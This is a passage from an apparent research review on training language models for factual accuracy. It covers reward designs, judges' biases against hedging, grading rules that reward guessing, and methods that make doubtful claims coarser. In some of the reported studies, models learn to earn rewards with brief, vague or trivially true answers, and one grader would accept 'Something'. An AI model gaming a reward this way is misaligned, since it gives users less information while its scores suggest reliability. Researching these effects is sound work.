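| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1R | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
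| C | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

The strict reward produced the most answers with full support but the lowest coverage, while rewarding only coverage produced the fewest such answers and the highest coverage. Wang and colleagues prefer a reward that combines support, coverage and relevance. It improved on the original model on every reported measure, but produced a third fewer fully supported answers than the strict reward.

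The trade-off was milder on the DeepSeek model when the reward weighted support and coverage equally. About half of the answers were then fully supported, up from 20.6% before training and about the same share as under the strict reward. Coverage rose from 0.364 to 0.457, and the answers kept 17.3 of their original 19.4 factual sentences.

Wang and colleagues adapted the reward G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1R from the Meta design and conclude that general rewards for detail and relevance do not solve the problem. But they replaced average precision with G, which changes the incentives considerably. If each sentence has a 0.9 probability of being supported, going from five sentences to 20 lowers the expected value of G by 0.47 and raises the detail bonus by only about 0.12. The reward performed poorly on the DeepSeek model, where it also cut the number of factual sentences by more than half, but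 this is weak evidence of how the original averaged reward would have performed.

Even the conclusion about Qwen is doubtful, because it depends on which biographies are counted. Average coverage under this reward was 0.418, lower than the original model's 0.459. If we exclude the biographies written without a source, coverage was higher under this reward, at 0.545 compared with 0.483.

### When longer answers only look less reliable

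The share of fully supported answers penalizes models that write more. The next table applies the earlier calculation to all of Qwen's results on FACTS Grounding. The estimate of support per sentence again assumes that errors are independent.

| Reward | Factual sentences | Fully supported | Estimated support per sentence | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
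| G | 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1R | 8.9 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 13.8 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R | 15.4 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| C | 28.4 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The five trained versions differ greatly in how many of their answers are fully supported, but hardly at all in the estimated reliability of a sentence. Rewarding only coverage produces answers six times as long as those under the strict reward. Just a quarter of these longer answers are fully supported, but a sentence in them may be almost as reliable as one under the strict reward. By the same estimate, the reward that combines support, coverage and relevance does slightly better than the strict one on LongFact and on biographies with a source text.

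These estimates are probably too high, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the answers that fail probably contain more unsupported sentences than the calculation assumes. But Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the share of fully supported answers or coverage did. Much of the apparent conflict between support and coverage may therefore come from counting an answer as a failure if it has even one unsupported sentence. Whether that measure is appropriate depends on the reader. Someone who will act on every sentence of a medical summary may prefer 4.6 sentences with an 81% chance of no errors.

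### Effects on other tasks

The strict reward also made Qwen worse at tasks it had not trained on. Its CL-bench score fell from 0.126 to 0.090, and its win rate in creative writing fell by about half. Creative writing contains few facts to check, so the model had probably learned to write less in general. On the DeepSeek model, the two rewards that gave G its full weight cut CL-bench scores from 0.064 to 0.025 or lower and reduced wins in creative writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that such rewards more easily overwrite the long-form style of a model trained on another model's reasoning, but they didn't test this.

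Coverage rewards had the opposite effect. With C alone, Qwen's CL-bench score rose to 0.159 and its creative-writing win rate to 0.376. CL-bench also uses checklists, so a model that has practiced covering lists of points has an advantage. The creative-writing result is harder to explain this way, but the judge may have preferred longer answers, as human raters often prefer detailed ones.

Wang and colleagues state that only the reward 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R improved both support and performance on the other tasks for both models. For Qwen, this depends on a difference of 0.002, because the reward adapted from Meta's improved both support and CL-bench and fell only that far below the original score for creative writing. The difference is much clearer for the DeepSeek model. Both models are small, and the researchers caution that larger ones may respond differently to all-or-nothing rewards.

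### An all-or-nothing reward that kept the correct facts

Strict rewards do not always remove correct information. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 models a reward of 0 if a checker found that an answer contradicted the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. This reward is easier to earn than G because a sentence that the documents neither confirm nor contradict still passes. They instructed the checker not to count omitted information as a factual error.

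Biographies by the 8-billion-parameter model shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in errors. Deleting the same number of claims at random would have removed about five correct ones.

This success also depended on the KL penalty, which GRPO can include to discourage the model from moving too far from the original model's output probabilities. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different weights for the penalty, the model trained with a weight of 0.001 earned the reward with brief, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The penalty works indirectly, by discouraging the model from abandoning the original model's way of answering, and the right weight may differ between models.

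Averaging led to a different problem in the same study. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model with VeriScore's precision as the reward, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, it was 53.9%. The researchers found that the model trained on precision had learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to replace informative details with trivially true, high-level statements. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict also led to true but less relevant statements.

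*Only Say What You Know* reports a much smaller difference between the two approaches. It compares the F1@K scores of several models trained with a VeriScore reward and with this all-or-nothing reward. Both rewards raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to about 68, and both changed the averages for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by less than one point. But F1@K gives credit for any supported claim, so it would miss the irrelevant and trivial statements that lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval.

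The account of high-level statements replacing details is the most direct evidence that rewarding verified claims can make answers less specific. It comes from reading examples, because none of these studies measured specificity.

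## When human preferences reward detail instead

Certainty-based rewards favor claims that are safe to make. Human preferences can push a model toward detail instead, because people often prefer detailed answers to vague ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a new answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher predicted scores.

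### Narrow misses and wide hits

Psychologists studied this preference long before chatbots. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates of uncertain quantities. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later described one of the comparisons in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*. Respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. About 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the true number.

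Their model of these preferences adds two penalties, and the estimate with the lower total is better:

L = |t − m| / g + h(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the estimate and g is its width. The first term measures the error in multiples of the estimate's width, so an error of a given size counts more against a narrow estimate. The second term, h(g), grows as the estimate gets wider.

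For example, suppose h(g) is α ln g, where α is how strongly a person dislikes wide estimates. The table shows how large α must be for that person to prefer the narrow estimate. The second and third rows use examples from *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990). The last row assumes that the novelist was born on 19 May 1958.

| Quantity and true value | Narrow estimate (first penalty) | Wide estimate (first penalty) | Narrow wins if α exceeds |
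|---|---|---|---|
| UN members, 159 | 140–150 (1.40) | 50–300 (0.06) | 0.42 |
| A person's age, 39 | 40–42 (1.00) | 25–40 (0.43) | 0.28 |
| US federal education spending, $22.5 billion | $18–20 billion (1.75) | $20–40 billion (0.38) | 0.60 |
| Novelist's birthday, 19 May 1958 | 22 March 1958 (58) | 1958 (0.12) | 9.8 |

A person with an α of 0.5 would choose the narrow estimate in the first two rows and the wide one in the third. In the last row, the wrong date misses by 58 times its own width, so a person would choose the year unless they disliked width more than twenty times as much as the UN comparison requires. The UN result therefore shows that people forgive near misses, not that they prefer any wrong detail to a vague truth. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of width, because the midpoint of the narrow estimate was slightly closer to 159. People may sometimes prefer the wide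 estimate instead. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that wide ranges may look like better forecasts in retrospect because they cover more outcomes.

Yaniv and Foster's respondents knew the right answer, but someone reading a chatbot's reply usually doesn't, so detail probably has more influence on which reply they prefer. Yaniv and Foster point out that people can reward a forecaster for being informative as soon as they hear the forecast, but can reward accuracy only once they learn the outcome.

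People also choose too much detail when they give estimates themselves. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges they were 95% sure of, only 43% of the ranges contained the true value. The median respondent would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave an informative answer they weren't confident in, even though they could have given a coarser one. A "don't know" option let them avoid choosing between an informative answer and one they were confident in.

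### Hedging in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against uncertainty in four datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. They searched the texts for weakeners, such as "I'm not sure", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, annotators preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

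These results concern hedging, not coarsening, so they don't show whether annotators would also mark down "1958" in place of a full date.

Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones (2.95% against 2.72%), and annotators favored plain texts over those with strengtheners by the same 9%. The comparison doesn't prove that hedges caused the rejections, since hedged answers may simply be worse. In the team's tests of nine chatbots on multiple-choice questions, 32% of answers with weakeners were correct, compared with 53% of those with strengtheners.

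A direct test of the reward model avoids this problem. The team had the model score responses to questions about capital cities that contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", without naming a city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Accuracy can't explain the gap because the responses gave no answers, but unfinished sentences are unusual input for a reward model.

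Training appears to pass this preference on to chatbots. The original GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse.

Hedges are useful to people who stand to lose something by relying on a wrong answer. In another experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 25 participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for choosing to look it up. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. For a different group, the assistant gave five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 rounds. That group made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the assistant's wording had become reliable again. An annotator who compares two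 texts has no such stake in whether the answer is true.

### Tests of newer judges

Language models now do much of this judging, and they also penalize hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against phrases that express how certain an answer is, especially those that express doubt.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested assertiveness and detail separately. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For each test, a language model rewrote the worse answer to add that feature and the better answer to weaken or remove it, changing as little else as possible. The researchers dropped any pair that a second model no longer ranked the way people had. They then measured how often a judge that had originally picked the better answer switched to the worse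 one. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge | Type | Switched for assertiveness (%) | Switched for concrete detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General chatbot | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 | General chatbot | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | General chatbot | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | Reward model | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM | Reward model | 20.6 | 38.2 |
| Auto-J 13B | Model fine-tuned to judge | 45.5 | 75.1 |
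| Prometheus 7B | Model fine-tuned to judge | 68.4 | 68.6 |

Detail barely misled the strongest chatbots, all more than a year old, but it misled some of the specialized judges most of the time. Part of the difference is noise, since Auto-J and Prometheus ranked only about two thirds of the unaltered pairs correctly, and an unreliable judge will change some verdicts whatever the rewrite adds. But accuracy is a poor predictor of this weakness. A reward model based on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was as accurate on the unaltered pairs as the Skywork model in the table, but changed its verdict because of added detail more than twice as often (18.9%).

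The detail in these tests is mostly decorative, such as extra figures and technical terms in an answer that is worse overall. A judge that isn't swayed by such detail might still prefer "22 March 1958" to "1958" when both are true, and it should if the reader wants the full date.

Vague text can also look attractive. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in models that predict human preferences, includes instructions for making an answer vaguer by mentioning many aspects of a topic without explaining any, so that it sounds comprehensive. A matching instruction produces a more concrete answer of about the same length that explains one aspect in depth. The comparison controls for length, but it trades breadth for depth and doesn't make individual claims less specific. When Meta's researchers trained a model for precision and detail, its answers became more general, and GPT-4o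 mostly preferred the original model's answers. At least one judge, then, penalized generality when it displaced what the user had asked for.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Test scores can add to the pressure for detail. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way.

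"Why Language Models Hallucinate" notes that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". It describes a test in which an open model was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. The real date is in autumn.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

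p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its formula gives 3.)

How the grader scores a coarser answer determines whether this kind of grading rewards an exact guess. The next table gives expected scores for the ten sampled birth dates, treating shares of samples as probabilities. The first two score columns assume the grader treats a coarser answer like "I don't know".

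| Answer | Exact date required, no penalty | Exact date required, penalty of 1 | Any true answer accepted, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1958 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1958 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The 1950s | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If grading is right-or-wrong and only the exact date counts, guessing a day is the best strategy, even if the model has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If any true answer counts, the same grading favors giving the decade. Penalizing wrong answers makes guessing the day lower the expected score, but it doesn't reward the model for giving a year it can get right.

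Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete. They suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least some threshold t. For the novelist, that would be the full date at a threshold of 0.3, the year at 0.75 and the decade at 0.95. A test of such responses would also have to give more credit for correct answers that are more specific, as GRANOLA QA does.

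### An agreement check under two grading rules

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how accuracy scores can discourage developers from selecting answers by agreement. They had each of four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software returned the first answer. Otherwise, the model declined. The table shows percentages of all questions. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

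| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, though, it removes 30 points of errors and only 7 points of correct answers. Using the check is worthwhile for all four models if an error does at least about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. The check also discards any information that two inconsistent answers share, such as a year, which DRAG is designed to keep.

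The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero-penalty case, they changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining. With penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Rewards for stating doubt accurately

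Reward models may give hedged text lower scores, so a developer who wants a model to label doubtful details instead of dropping them has to reward the labeling. Kalai and colleagues cite several approaches to expressing degrees of doubt, including *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), on training models to reason about their uncertainty.

A simple reward of this kind gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that has probability p of being correct and states p as its confidence has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². If only the exact date counts as correct and the model has a 40% chance of being right, "22 March 1958, 40% sure" has an expected reward of 0.16, while the same date stated with full confidence has −0.20.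 The reward therefore encourages the model to give the exact date and state its uncertainty.

If the grader accepts any true answer, however, the year scores 0.81 and the decade 1.00 when each is given with accurately stated confidence. Like the logarithmic reward in *LoVeC*, this reward encourages honest wording but does not keep answers specific. Hedging also becomes awkward when confidence is very low. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, where naming the season would tell the reader more.

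### Combining certainty with a taste for detail

Human preferences can offset the pressure towards vague answers, but how well they do so depends on whether the rater, whether a person or a model, can tell which details are true. Suppose the reward for the novelist's birth date is the share of samples that support the answer, plus a weight w times the answer's information gain on Ellinger and Groh's scale (1 for the day, 0.539 for the year and 0.360 for the decade). One rater credits all detail, and another credits only correct detail. The table shows the answer with the highest expected reward.

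| Weight on detail, w | Rater credits all detail | Rater credits only correct detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The 1950s | The 1950s |
| 0.7 | 1958 | The 1950s |
| 1 | 1958 | 1958 |
| 2 | 22 March 1958 | 1958 |

With the first rater, the full date wins once w exceeds about 1.08, even though only four of the ten samples support it. With the second rater, the date never beats the year, however large w is, because the year has a higher share of samples and a higher expected gain. A strong preference for detail is therefore much safer when the rater checks the facts. Meta's factuality reward similarly pairs a relevance judgment with a separate checker that verifies the claims.

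The evidence for the two pressures is uneven. Researchers have trained models on rewards for certainty or support and counted the correct facts gained or lost, but the evidence that preferences favor detail comes mostly from studies of numerical estimates, hedged wording and deliberately altered answers. To compare the two pressures directly, researchers could train the same model separately on each kind of reward and measure how specific its correct and incorrect claims become.

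## Rewriting long answers to reach a chosen reliability

Rewards and preferences usually change the specificity of answers as a side effect. A developer can also adjust specificity directly by setting a limit on errors, making doubtful claims less specific until the answer meets the limit, and measuring how much information is lost. DRAG and the training by Ellinger and Groh do something similar for answers with a single fact. A biography may contain fifty claims with different degrees of doubt, so a system for long answers has to choose a level of detail for each claim.

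### A ladder of coarser claims

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv call this approach selective abstraction. They illustrate it with a mistake Google's chatbot Bard made in February 2023, when it credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier. Without the word "first", the claim would have been true and still informative.

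Their method has six steps:

1. The model answers the prompt as usual.
2. The model splits its answer into atomic claims.
3. The model gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a ladder of coarser versions. Each version changes one detail and follows from the version before it. The model then gives every version its own confidence.
5. Software keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version qualifies.
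6. The model combines the remaining claims into a fluent text.

The table applies this to the novelist's birth date. The confidences and the counts of people in a database who fit each version are invented. The last column gives a measure of information, which the next part explains.

| Version | Confidence | People it fits | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 22 March 1958 | 40 | 80 | 0.73 |
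| Born in March 1958 | 45 | 2,400 | 0.52 |
| Born in 1958 | 90 | 29,000 | 0.37 |
| Born in the 1950s | 97 | 290,000 | 0.23 |
| Born in the twentieth century | 99 | 6,000,000 | 0.04 |

At a threshold of 30, the text keeps the full date. At 50 or 80 it gives only the year, and at 95 it gives only the decade.

Confidence rises as claims become more general partly because the researchers tell the model to score them that way. This keeps the scores logically consistent, but it makes a jump from 40 to 90 weak evidence that the model has the year right.

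Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps in the ladders by hand and found that 96.2% were less specific than the previous version and followed from it. Language model judges checked 500 answers after the final rewriting and found that 95.6% of the selected versions had been kept in full. Editing claims separately could remove a detail that another claim refers to, but only four of the 114 references between claims in ten biographies broke in a way that left a claim unclear.

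### Counting the entities a claim fits

The researchers evaluate a rewritten answer by its risk and its coverage. If S of its n claims are correct,

risk = 1 − S/n

so risk is simply the share of claims that factual precision leaves out. Coverage here means the share of the original answer's information that the rewritten answer retains:

coverage = total information of the rewritten claims / total information of the original claims

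The information in a claim depends on how many entities of the same kind fit it. If E is the number of all such entities and E_c is the number that fit claim c, then

I(c) = 1 − log E_c / log E

The logarithms are entropies. Picking out one person from E equally likely people requires log E units of information, and log E_c units are still needed once we know the claim. I(c) is the fraction of the original log E units that the claim supplies. It is 0 for a claim that fits everyone, such as "she is a person", and 1 for a claim that fits only one person.

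Software counts entities by turning each claim into two questions and answering them from Wikidata, a public database. For "born in London", the questions are how many people there are and how many of them were born in London. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28.

CORE also gives more weight to surprising claims, but its final score does not penalize making claims less specific. Here the information scores add up, and making a claim less specific always lowers the total.

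Suppose an answer contains only two claims about the novelist. The first is her birth date, which has the wrong day and carries information of 0.73. The second is that she wrote novels, which is true and carries information of 0.40. The answer's risk is 50%. Deleting the date reduces the risk to zero but leaves coverage at 35%. Replacing the date with the correct year also reduces the risk to zero, and leaves coverage at 68%.

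### Lower risk at the same coverage

Raising the threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the trade-off across all thresholds. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of retained information.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biographies and 76 questions from LongFact. An agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b searched Wikipedia and marked each claim as supported or unsupported. The researchers checked the agent against 500 claims they had labelled themselves, many of them coarse. Of the claims the agent marked as supported, 92.2% were correct, and it found 90.5% of all the correct claims.

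The closest comparison is a method that deletes every claim below the threshold. The table gives the area under the curve, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, abstraction | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 13.99 | 12.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 36.42 | 28.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 32.38 | 27.86 |
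| Qwen3 30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 15.79 | 14.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 30.27 | 27.26 |

Abstraction does better in all ten comparisons, by an average of 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on LongFact. The largest relative improvement, 35.61%, is for GPT-5.2's biographies, but it is the smallest of the five biography improvements in absolute terms because GPT-5.2 made few errors to begin with.

A second method with a full curve lets the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a ladder. Abstraction beats this method by much less, 7.13% on biographies and 8.28% on LongFact, and does very slightly worse on gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing doubtful claims with coarser ones, and less from the ordered ladder.

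The other five methods each produce a single answer instead of a curve, so the researchers compared risks at equal coverage. Two have the model revise its whole answer, either once or repeatedly. A third asks the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty as it writes. The last two are DRAG, adapted to long text, and chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its own draft. Abstraction's average risk was 4 to 26 percentage points lower than theirs, although for gpt-oss-20b on LongFact, revising the whole answer gave a risk about two points lower than abstraction. DRAG's risk was 16 points higher than abstraction's on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact.

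Abstraction increased the average time to write a biography with gpt-oss-120b from 109 to 281 seconds. At a threshold of 80, it lowered the risk from 80.9% to 64.2% and kept 75.8% of the information. Having the model reason for longer instead took 231 seconds and lowered the risk only to 79.3%.

### How often a coarser version helps

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler ladder in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. Each claim has one coarse version, and the system keeps the original, uses the coarse version or drops the claim. The choice depends on how well the available evidence seems to support each version, not just on the model's confidence. A supported claim earns 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its coarse form. A dropped claim earns 0, and an unsupported one loses 1 point in either form. The utility is the average score over all the original claims.

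In the main test, GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 LongFact prompts contained 11,705 claims. Some counts in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published shares.

| Method | Kept as written | Made coarser | Dropped | Unsupported claims left | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11,705 | 0 | 0 | 901 | 0.846 |
| Deletion only | 10,823 | 0 | 882 | 133 | 0.902 |
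| Ladder, fixed thresholds | 8,840 | 2,108 | 757 | 72 | 0.852 |
| Ladder, calibrated thresholds | 10,824 | 261 | 620 | 150 | 0.913 |
| Ladder, perfect knowledge of support | 10,803 | 253 | 649 | 0 | 0.936 |

The calibrated ladder keeps nearly the same number of detailed claims as deletion. Its advantage comes from 261 coarse claims, about 2% of the total. These add roughly 245 supported claims and 17 unsupported ones, so the ladder beats deletion if a coarse claim is worth more than about 0.07 of a detailed one, and the exact weight of 0.6 hardly matters for this comparison.

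The fixed thresholds were much too cautious. They coarsened about 1,850 more claims than the calibrated thresholds did, but left only 78 fewer unsupported claims.

Only 253 of the 901 unsupported claims had a coarse version that the evidence supported, so even perfect knowledge of the evidence would not have corrected the rest. Using more levels of coarseness might correct more of them, and Goren and colleagues found an average of more than four coarser versions per claim. But the coarsest versions may contain little information. The fixed weight of 0.6 does not reflect this loss, since it gives "born in 1958" and "born in the twentieth century" the same credit.

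Huang and colleagues warn that coarsening could make weak systems look trustworthy just because their answers are vague. They recommend reporting both an answer's precision and how much supported detail it keeps.

### From a target risk to a threshold

Models' confidence scores often don match their actual reliability, so a confidence threshold of 80 does not ensure that 80% of the remaining claims are true. Goren and colleagues therefore choose the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of answers whose claims they have checked. For each original claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the method would select a correct version. This threshold is 0 if the original claim is correct. For n calibration claims and a target risk of α, they sort these thresholds and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

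Suppose there are nine calibration claims. Five are correct as written, and the other four become correct at thresholds of 45, 60, 70 and 85. For a target risk of 20%, the threshold for new answers is the eighth-smallest value (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 70.

This procedure comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use checked examples to give guarantees about new ones without assuming that the model is well calibrated. They do assume that the checked and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, as when they all come from the same random draw. If a new claim is exchangeable with the nine calibration claims, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the ten possible positions, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration value.

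In tests, the calibration set was 30% of the prompts, or only about 55 biographies or 23 LongFact questions. The risk averaged close to the target but varied between runs. Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand claims from 55 biographies provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones. When the researchers chose thresholds on LongFact and applied them to biographies, risk control became less accurate but did not fail.

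In the theorem, a dropped claim also appears to count as correct. If a rewrite drops 30 of 100 claims and 10 of the remaining 70 are wrong, the risk is 10% by this count, but about 14% of the claims left in the text are wrong.

### Guarantees that an empty answer can meet

Mohri and Hashimoto offer a stronger guarantee, that an entire answer is correct with a chosen probability. They delete the claims with the lowest confidence first. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest confidence threshold that leaves only correct claims, and then pick a threshold by the same rule of positions. With GPT-4, this raised the share of fully correct biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. The proof requires an option that is always correct, which here is the empty answer.

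With 50 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the rule selects the 46th-smallest threshold, so the least reliable answers effectively determine the threshold for all the others. If several of them contain a mistake with a very high confidence score, the filter deletes nearly everything.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer from supplied reference texts and found that answers were often empty or of little use at high reliability targets. The usual measure counts empty answers as correct, so a system that returns nothing for 60% of questions and is fully correct on 75% of the rest scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90%. The researchers therefore also report how often an answer is non-empty, how often non-empty answers are fully correct, and whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question.

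The guarantee also failed when its assumption did not hold. Calibrating on claims by GPT-4 and testing on claims by Qwen3 4B could lower the share of correct answers below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones reduced the share sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the share to the target but left many more answers empty.

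Two related methods are designed to lose less content. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to claims that depend on one another, such as the steps of an argument. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws new answers from the part of the model's distribution where confidence is high, instead of cutting claims from finished answers. It reports more useful results than filtering.

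### An imprecise claim as a set of answers

Deleting claims cannot help when the answer is a single fact. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang and colleagues treat an imprecise claim as a set of possible answers and use calibration data to decide how large the set should be. They widen the set by adding sampled answers in order of similarity rather than frequency. If the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, for example, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 was sampled more often. The coarser claim should fit the answers in the set and exclude the rest.

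For the ten sampled birth dates, the set starts with 22 March 1958, which covers 40% of the samples. Adding 19 May 1958 raises coverage to 70%, and "in the spring of 1958" fits both dates. Adding 15 August 1958 raises it to 90% and widens the claim to "in 1958". Adding the last date widens the claim to "in 1957 or 1958". This method can produce levels of detail that the standard levels of month, year and decade would miss.

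The researchers choose the share of samples by testing each possible share on calibration questions with known answers and counting the errors. They accept a share only if a statistical test rejects the possibility of a true error rate above a limit ε. Suppose ε is 30% and a share of 70% gives wrong claims for 120 of 500 questions. If the true error rate were 30% or more, an error count this low would occur less than 1% of the time, so the share passes.

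The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of calibration questions, the average error rate on new questions is at most ε. Here α is the chance that the calibration set is misleading, and ε is the target risk. New questions must come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The test does not require errors to fall steadily as the set grows, which matters because the written claim does not always match its set. For 53 such claims, a person listed the answers that fitted each one. These lists had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91 against the intended sets.

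The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one, and an answer counts as correct if the grader accepts it. The grader is instructed to accept "Something" and "Living thing" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, so a system that always replied "Something" would meet any error limit.

Actual error rates stayed close to the chosen limits, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the claims were not trivially true. They also measured informativeness as −log P(claim | prompt), replacing people's names with "PersonX" so that knowledge about those people would not affect the estimate. Informativeness fell steadily as the sets covered more samples. Telling the model to be less specific until it was confident enough gave much less control and often produced claims with little information.

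The models that the team trained to rewrite claims in one step raised factual precision on biographies, but sometimes removed nearly all the content. One model rewrote the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played "10" one-day internationals, changing the number first to a range of 0 to 143 and then to "a positive integer".

### Requesting a level of factuality

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to meet a target the user states in the prompt, such as 80% or 100% correct claims. To create examples, they had Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, write biographies. GPT-4 split these into claims, and the researchers used Mistral's probability of calling a claim "True" as its confidence in that claim. They then removed the least confident claims one at a time until the rest met the target when checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4 joined the remaining claims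 into a text, and the researchers trained Mistral on 3,302 such examples. The method deletes claims but doesn't make them less specific.

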